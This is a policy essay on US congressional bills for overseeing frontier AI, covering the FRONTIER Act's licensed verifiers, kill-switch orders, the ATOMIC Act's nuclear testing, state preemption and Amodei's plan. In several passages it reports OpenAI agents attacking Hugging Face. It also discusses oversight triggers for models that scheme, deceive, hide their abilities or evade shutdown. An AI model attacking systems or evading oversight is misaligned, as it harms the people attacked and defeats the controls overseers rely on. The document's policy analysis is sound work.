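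Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary published on a blog about security rules for chemical plants, noted that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority. But it argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes the programme "a de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. The first claim is fair, but the prediction is too confident because the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

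The sponsors also restrained the department in a way that limited-government conservatives should like. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Officials therefore could not, on their own, lower the compute threshold and bring smaller companies under the law.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed inspectors

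In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published *The Great American AI Act*, a 269-page discussion draft. It went well beyond frontier models, covering subjects such as labour-market data and employment forecasts. On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

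Their bill in the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), assigns oversight to the Commerce Department and gives larger companies more duties. It defines size by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
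| Large frontier | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A large developer that trained or ran a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day. To register, a developer would name its owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill lists no grounds for refusing registration. Most other violations by developers would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

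The bill does require a licence, but for inspectors rather than models. To verify the largest developers, a private group would have to show Commerce that it was independent of the AI industry and had sound methods. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works similarly, though utilities run it themselves.

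Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities and were paid by the issuers. The threat of losing a licence should help, but the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another source of discipline. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury that a verifier caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few groups would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. Utilities made much the same argument about reactors in the 1950s.

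Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced "catastrophic risk" to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave help with a weapon beyond what public sources offer, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. The bill lists nuclear weapons alongside chemical, biological, radiological and cyber weapons.

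Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it, whereas Wasil and colleagues proposed fixed limits. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits but has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes the bill's test, although its risk is 100 times the example limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues gave. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Conservatives have long wanted agencies to weigh benefits against costs. But the people who gain from a model may not be the people who bear its risk, a problem Friedman discussed as "neighbourhood effects".

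The bill covers models that companies use only internally, which matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI did not plan to release. Its 72-hour reporting rule would probably have changed little in that case, because OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly two days after discovering it. OpenAI took longer to discover the attack than to disclose it, and only better monitoring would have shortened that delay. A verifier with access to OpenAI's systems might have found the weakness beforehand.

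Commerce may raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but may not lower them. This keeps officials from extending the law to small firms, but it also prevents them from lowering the thresholds as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a newcomer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations after two years using an eighth of the compute, and would be exempt from the act, including its incident-reporting requirement.

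*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident confidentially to Commerce, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them if it found out. The omission is hard to defend on limited-government grounds, since a protected employee can reveal a problem without the government stationing an inspector in the building. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI, although state attorneys general could request the reports and sue to enforce parts of the act.

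### Orders to switch a model off

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill for emergencies, on the day the FRONTIER Act appeared. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to build the technical means to obey and to report incidents. Moran had introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

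The kill-switch bill applies to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations on the chips in the earlier examples, which is a little below the threshold in the other bills. The same sum will buy more operations as computing gets cheaper, so the bill's threshold in operations will rise even if Congress doesn't amend the law. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

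In arguing for the bill, Moran said that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", but that stewardship means humans keep the ability to control what they build. He did not base his case on the size of government or on nuclear history. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Tea Party veteran Brendan Steinhauser, and the AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall works, both backed the bill.

Such an order has a fairly good nuclear precedent, though the sponsors may not have had it in mind. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. An emergency order like this interferes with a business only after something has gone wrong, so it is easier to reconcile with limited government than a permit that every company needs.

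The FRONTIER Act also gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power. The kill-switch bill's possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, and a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade shutdown. The $100 million threshold is low for software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost large American companies billions of dollars in July 2024. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent risk of catastrophe, which it defines as harm on a much larger scale. Commerce would have to support a final order with written findings of fact, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Commerce could also restrict a model for particular users or purposes and leave it running for everyone else, which is valuable when hospitals and banks may depend on the same model. The FRONTIER Act better meets Hayek's standard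 that people should be able to know the rules beforehand.

Neither bill would work well on open-weight models, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them.

A conservative might still prefer a statute to the current approach. POLITICO reported that the White House had recently and abruptly restricted new OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. Foreign governments noticed, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Officials already hold up releases without the written findings that the FRONTIER Act would require. A law with clear conditions could make that power more predictable,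 but it would reduce it only if it also stopped the White House from acting in other ways.

### The ATOMIC Act

Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with the most nuclear content, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 27 July 2026. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Jacobs, 2026), the national laboratories would test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safety limits, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. The laboratories would also help develop ways to contain and reduce these threats.

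According to Jacobs' announcement, the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported that a company would also qualify by using an enormous amount of training compute. If spending is the only test, a lean company could train a very capable model without being covered. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a developer could do fourteen such runs before reaching $2 billion.

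The newspaper also gave the compute threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which must be a mistake, because a machine that fast would need about 250 billion of the chips in the earlier examples. The figure makes sense as the total number of operations in a training run, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses it that way.

**What counts as an incident.** Deseret News listed five kinds of "AI nuclear incident" from the bill's text:

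1. A model gives information or help that is likely to serve someone who wants to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully.
2. A model generates restricted data, the "born secret" category.
3. People lose control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
4. A foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to such a system or interferes with it.
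5. A model schemes in matters involving nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The second item is the best argument for using government laboratories. An AI company's engineers can test whether its model writes malicious software by running the program, but they cannot easily test whether it has worked out a real secret of weapon design, because the correct answer is classified and few of the company's staff may see it. A model might also reach the secret by combining public documents, as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb. Only people with clearances could then tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. Unlike many federal programmes, the bill would have the government do work that private AI auditors could not do without its cooperation.

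The ATOMIC Act may still be aimed at a danger where AI adds fairly little, because a bomb design is of little use without fissile material. A maker of biological weapons faces no equally scarce ingredient, and the Act does not cover pathogens. Its subject is so narrow that the federal role is beyond dispute, which is its strength on limited-government grounds but also its main weakness as protection against catastrophe. Supporters can reply that the laboratories can start with the subject they know best. The third and fourth items also cover the security of plants and weapons, where an AI system good at hacking could do harm without making plutonium.

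Andrew Caprio, a military legislative assistant to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the biggest developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many of them, such as DeepSeek, train their models on the answers of larger models. This is partly right, but DeepSeek also trains large models of its own, and a model trained on another's answers can lack that model's safeguards. A laboratory would learn little about whether a Chinese model refuses to discuss weapon design from finding that an American model reliably does.

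The programme would run for seven years. The Energy Department would report to Congress within the first year on the risks it had seen and whether new laws were needed, then send annual updates. The expiry date gives some protection against the programme growing, although Congress can renew a programme without much thought. The bill also includes a commitment to protect the trade secrets that companies would have to share.

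### Is testing a condition of release?

Public accounts of the ATOMIC Act differ on whether companies would only have to let government scientists examine their models or would also have to wait for their approval. Companies have less to fear from examination alone. Deseret News reported that Maloy wants the laboratories to test models before companies deploy them publicly. Caprio described the testing as an outside look at what a model can do and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it", adding that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Jacobs' announcement, however, calls the bill's provisions "common-sense guardrails". Each office may have chosen the word that its party's voters prefer.

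Testing before release can mean that a company may not release a model until the laboratory has finished testing it, or only that the company must provide access early enough for the laboratory to look first. Jacobs' announcement fits the second meaning better, because it describes developers supplying secure access and technical information but mentions no power to block a model. But the ATOMIC Act closely resembles the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the name of its programme, its seven-year term and its focus on scheming, and that bill forbids release by a developer that won't take part. Maloy and Jacobs' public descriptions don't show whether they kept this ban, and a conservative who objects to permits should want to know before supporting the bill.

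None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Those introduced since 2025 will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then.

| Bill | What could stop a model | Who decides | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group | A refusal after a 90-day review, against a presumption of approval | Commerce Department | Expired in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | The developer's failure to take part in testing | Energy Department, with fines | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
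| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order | Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency order | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced in the House |
| ATOMIC Act | Unclear | Energy Department does the testing | In the House Science Committee |

Maloy, the ATOMIC Act's sponsor, was the only Republican on the bill in its early weeks, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was before the Science Committee at the end of July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

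### How many small-government Republicans make the comparison

None of the Republicans behind these plans and bills appear to both call themselves supporters of small government and argue from the nuclear analogy. Hurd made the comparison but was a moderate. Romney, Jerry Moran and Hawley argued from national security or on behalf of workers, and their arguments did not depend on AI resembling a bomb or a reactor.

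Maloy comes closest to making the limited-government case for using nuclear control as a model. She holds an annual summit on regulatory reform in Utah, and she told Deseret News that she was acting because of people who "really care that we get AI regulations right and not over-regulate it". She wanted to avoid "waiting until there's a problem". This is a limited-government argument for gathering evidence early, before a disaster leads Congress to write sweeping rules, and Beall made a similar one. But Maloy did not say that Washington should oversee AI because it oversees nuclear technology. When she announced the bill, she praised the national laboratories' nuclear security experts, whom she wants to work on a nuclear problem. Jacobs invoked Three Mile Island, but she too was talking about a literal nuclear accident.

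Other Republicans have accepted a federal role for different reasons. Senator Lummis based her case on interstate commerce. In September, Majority Leader John Thune said he was open to guardrails. His openness may matter more than any sponsor's argument because he largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor, but he did not tie his remark to nuclear control or commit to any of these bills.

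Republicans who write AI bills have good reason to avoid comparing them to reactor licensing. Their party is trying to loosen that licensing, so the comparison would give opponents their best argument. National laboratories are much safer to mention because they do defence work, employ voters in several Republican states and do not issue permits.

The four-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction of a position that a Republican could hold, and its parts come from different people. Steinhauser has the small-government background, Hurd supplied the analogy, and Maloy's bill uses nuclear expertise for a narrow purpose. Someone may yet combine them, but the bills do not depend on that combination. A member who rejects the analogy could still vote for the ATOMIC Act, because a model that helps someone build a nuclear weapon is dangerous whether or not AI itself resembles a weapon.

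## Market-led alternatives and the dispute over state laws

Many Republicans would vote against all of these bills. They prefer a market-led approach, which they usually call "light-touch", that relies on competition, liability, insurance and voluntary standards, with government acting mainly after harm. Its supporters agree that nobody should need a permit to release an AI model, but they disagree about whether the federal government should oversee frontier models in some milder way and whether states may regulate AI when Congress has not.

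### What the market-led programme contains

The programme mostly applies existing law to what people do with AI. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House subcommittee that every state already has general laws against harmful uses. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which announced in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI as they cover anything else. If a bank's model rejects applicants because of their race, the state can sue the bank under the law it would use against a prejudiced loan officer, and nobody has to inspect the model beforehand. Thierer is also open to new federal liability rules and transparency requirements if they pass a strict cost-benefit test.

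Voluntary standards are meant to prevent some of the harm that lawsuits punish only afterward. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence*, a free-market agenda for the Congress that began in January 2025, praises companies for writing their own ethical guidelines and warns that heavy-handed rules could discourage them from doing more.

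The last part of the programme is exemption from old rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to provide it. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) explains how it would work. A company would ask for a waiver of a particular federal regulation for its AI product. The responsible agency would weigh the risks and the company's plan to reduce them. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say. A waiver would last up to two years, and four renewals could extend it to ten. The same office would send Congress a yearly list of regulations to repeal or amend, which Congress could approve by simple majorities without a filibuster.

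The waivers could not override federal statutes, state laws or a consumer's right to sue. The rules likely to be waived are fairly mundane. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax a rule requiring lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, because some models' decisions are hard to explain. Other likely candidates are the many transport rules that assume a human driver.

A waiver is of little use to frontier developers now because almost no federal regulations apply to frontier models. That would change if Congress passed a frontier AI law and told the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules. The SANDBOX Act covers even regulations that Congress has ordered an agency to write, so a White House office could excuse one company from them for ten years. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* attacks the bill from the left as a mechanism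 for broad deregulation, but a reader of Hayek should be uneasy too, because granting exemptions company by company gives officials as much room for favouritism as granting permits that way. Repealing a bad rule for everyone would fit Hayek's standard better.

Advocates of the market-led approach accept more of a federal role than their slogans suggest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute rejects licensing, a new AI agency and any world body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it would leave threats from bad actors to the national security agencies. Citizens Against Government Waste still calls for "strategic national guardrails" in *Artificial Intelligence The Smart Way Is Stay Out of the Way* (2026). Thierer goes further than either group and wants NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more money and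 authority from Congress. He therefore disagrees with the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act mostly about whether, and how far, federal experts may compel a company to cooperate.

### Do regulators know enough?

Hayek argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and free-market writers apply this argument to AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would require regulators to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives, and rank them by cost-effectiveness and net benefit. Londono, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, warns against rigid rules that could stifle AI before people fully understand its benefits.

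This is a strong objection to rules on how companies must train models, because officials would be guessing. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would give officials the evidence they lack. When the institute wrote its agenda, it could reasonably call fears of uncontrollable AI "highly speculative". Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the public knows the details because OpenAI disclosed the attack and let investigators in. Anyone who wants evidence before regulation needs a way to get it from companies that would not volunteer it.

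The nuclear comparison mostly strengthens the objection, because the people who best understood the first bombs worked for the government, while the people who best understand AI work for companies. The narrow subject of the ATOMIC Act is an exception.

### Do rules outlast their purpose?

Thierer attributes American dominance of the internet to Congress's decision in the 1990s to let digital technology be "born free". A rule that seems sensible for one generation of technology can hold back the next, and the officials, lawyers and consultants who work with it have reasons to keep it. Reactor licensing is the best example for critics of regulation, so a Republican who brings up nuclear regulation invites this argument.

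Kraus replies that an outdated rule may need rewriting rather than repeal, since self-driving cars arguably need new standards. Congress can also set an expiry date, as the sponsors of the ATOMIC Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, becomes too weak rather than too strict as training gets more efficient.

### Do large firms gain from regulation?

Filling in forms costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", and Bolt (2026) argues in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation could cement the biggest firms' dominance.

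Congress can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. That would reduce their compliance costs but would not prevent lobbying, because the largest companies would still know the regulator best and have the most to gain from influencing it. The critics can cite good evidence from nuclear history. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and utilities got the liability cap they wanted.

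Under a market-led policy, companies rich enough to influence a regulator can still influence votes on whether to create one. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political groups that would target politicians sceptical of AI.

### Does delay hand the lead to China?

The argument that has wide support among Republicans is that if Washington slows American developers and Beijing does not slow its own, the most powerful AI may belong to a government that uses it for surveillance and repression. Elon Musk once told Ted Cruz that the chance of machines taking over within ten years was perhaps 10 or 20%. According to Government Technology's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, Cruz joked in reply that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than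 Chinese.

His evidence comes from Europe. In the account that Saunders gives

 in *AIPolitics 29* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson simply warned about China when he opposed a halt to AI development, whereas Cruz points to what he thinks regulation did to a whole continent. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He blames Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" of technology.

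The comparison proves less than Cruz suggests. He gives half the credit to shale oil and gas. The American population grew by about 30% over the period, far faster than Europe's, and Britain left the European Union in 2020. Kraus adds that most of the EU's major technology rules came after American companies were already dominant. He finds Cruz more convincing about Europe's 27 national sets of rules, which make it hard for a company to expand. That supports a single American rule but doesn't show that the rule should be weak.

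Some regulation also helps the United States compete. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed requiring location tracking on advanced chips so that officials can enforce export controls. An AI system's American origin is also little reassurance if nobody controls the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company based in New York, were American.

Nuclear history supports both sides of this argument. Federal control of weapons did not cause the United States to lose the arms race. But China now builds far more reactors than the United States, though licensing is only part of the reason.

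### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Thierer had argued for such a moratorium as a "learning period". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had. She called the provision a violation of states' rights. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Cruz's Senate version a "federal AI power grab".

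Some supporters of light regulation also opposed the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted her state to keep regulation light, but the moratorium would have undone a law protecting children that the legislature had just passed. According to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to remove the provision.

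Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter, five-year version with some exemptions, but it collapsed within days. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. He told The Dispatch that China was not regulating AI province by province, and that a patchwork of state laws was like putting water in America's own petrol tank.

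The vote made Republicans look more united than they were, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the provision once they knew they had lost. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, said the provision's backers had meant it as a "messaging amendment" and never expected it to leave committee. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), he argued that Washington should go first and define which "lanes" belong to the states.

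### Three answers from the same principles

Someone who believes in limited government can reach any of three conclusions about who should oversee AI, depending on which part of that tradition they value most.

| Who should make the rules | Principle that comes first | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Free trade among the states | Thierer on frontier models | A federal regulator may grow |
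| The states | Government close to the voters | Greene, Heritage | One large state can set the rule for everyone |
| Neither | As few rules as possible | The 2025 moratorium, which set no federal standard | Lawsuits cannot cover the worst disasters |

Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made the case for the states in the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence*. He relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people any power that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He argued that states could coordinate voluntarily, as they did when they adopted a common code for commercial contracts. But he accepted that Congress should handle some national security matters and may regulate interstate commerce. An AI-designed pathogen is a national security matter, and selling a model in fifty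 states is interstate commerce, so his argument supports state laws on deepfakes and schools better than state laws on frontier models.

Haskins also wrote that the Constitution does not let Congress impose a blanket ban on state regulation of a new technology. He is partly right, because the Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about sports betting that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. But Congress can override state laws by regulating private companies, or by giving companies a right to act free of state rules. It gave airlines such a right in 1978, when it deregulated them and barred states from controlling their fares and routes. A carefully written AI moratorium could probably follow that example.

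Supporters of a single national rule cannot count on courts to provide one. Thierer notes that courts may strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs.

States do have a patchwork of AI laws, but it is less extensive for frontier models than for AI in general. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and Citizens Against Government Waste counts about 100 measures that became law in 38 states. Only a few of these deal with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to disclose how they manage that risk, and New York's governor said her state had built on California's framework. Filing two similar reports gives a company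 much less reason to complain than fifty conflicting rules would.

### How nuclear law divides the work

Nuclear law offers a compromise between the first two rows of the table. In 1976 California barred utilities from building new reactors until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of spent fuel. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could decide whether reactors were safe.

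In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with the utilities about safety but upheld California's law on economic grounds. Only the federal government regulates radiation hazards, apart from limited powers it has handed to the states, so a state may not ban a reactor because it fears an accident. But states keep their traditional authority over whether they need a power plant, what electricity costs and how people use land. The court accepted California's argument that, without a disposal site, spent fuel could pile up and make reactors unpredictably expensive.

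States also kept their liability law. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety regulation did not block a jury's award of $10 million in punitive damages over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, who worked at a fuel plant in Oklahoma. A company that complied with federal rules could therefore still be liable for damages under state law.

For AI, a similar division would give the federal government authority over the training, security and testing of frontier models. States would keep their power over data-centre sites, electricity prices, schools, the protection of children and lawsuits for damages. Thierer proposes something close to this, separating the development of frontier models from how people use AI. Both federal-first and states-first conservatives would get much of what they want.

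The division would be harder to maintain for AI. California's reactor law affected only reactors in California, but one state's rule about training changes the model everywhere, as Frazier told Congress. Safety is also harder to separate from other purposes. A state that bars chatbots from discussing suicide methods with children is protecting children, but it is also telling developers how their models must behave.

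The federal government excluded the states from regulating nuclear safety because a federal agency was already doing so, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed state AI rules without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act, whose draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, is closer to the nuclear model because it also imposes federal duties.

### What the White House has done

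When Congress would not override state laws, Trump tried to discourage them. His executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told officials to identify state laws that burdened AI developers. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration relied on lawsuits, pressure over federal funds and an appeal to Congress. Route Fifty reported that the order made exceptions for child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI, among other subjects. In March 2026 the White House followed with a National Policy Framework to guide Congress. *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (McGarry, 2026) welcomed the framework as an alternative to heavy-handed state rules.

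The administration moved towards oversight in early June, when Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. A few weeks earlier, Steinhauser and other allies had asked him to require approval of the most powerful models. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan called the order an important step but wanted a law. A voluntary review places little restriction on liberty, but the developer that most needs checking can decline it.

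The White House's informal interventions were less voluntary. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. A company has good reason to agree to what officials suggest if it knows they can delay its product without a written rule.

Trump's statements in the autumn did not settle the policy. In mid-September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, in Shenzhen, he again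 warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

The September post deserves more attention from limited-government conservatives than the word "hoax" does. Thierer also thinks existing law is enough for most purposes, but he means public statutes that courts apply to everyone. Trump wrote that the guardrail AI needs is a strong president, which would leave the rules to the judgement of each president in turn.

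### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises an outline for federal legislation that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026. Under the outline, developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run through a defined legal process. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

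On China, Amodei proposed combining these rules with strict chip controls, a block on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

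Republicans had been suspicious of such warnings for some time. Cruz had dismissed an earlier bill as the product of far-fetched fears spread by "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs". In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). By October, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI executives as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

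Sacks also made a simpler reply, that a company that wants to slow down does not need Washington's permission. Bolt (2026) endorsed this in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, and Speaker Johnson said much the same. They are right about a single company. Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January and now waits 14 days before a new model may help improve later ones. But a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei argues that one defector is enough to endanger the public, which is the usual reason for passing a law rather than relying on voluntary promises.

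Tillis, who rejected Trump's word "hoax", wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then write some of the industry's rules into law. The Manhattan Project is an odd comparison for self-regulation, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would be a better one.

Whether the capture charge is fair depends on which of Amodei's rules it targets. Testing and resident evaluators would burden Anthropic as much as its closest rivals. A limit on the whole industry's pace is more suspect because it could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the front.

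Critics have more grounds to object to an earlier proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that POLITICO obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

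Anthropic therefore faces opposite accusations of self-interest, from Sacks for wanting too much regulation and from safety advocates for wanting too little. Its motives don't determine which rules are good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against Sunday liquor sales had the support of both Baptists, who believed in them, and bootleggers, who profited from them. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to read the law closely, but they did not make the Baptists wrong. A conservative could likewise examine Amodei's plan closely, accepting incident reports and outside testing but rejecting federal control of the industry's pace.

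### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She opposes a light-touch approach and would not override state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said AI will be a top priority.

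Democrats can now decide which bills get a vote, but they cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which will almost certainly require some Republicans. A bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

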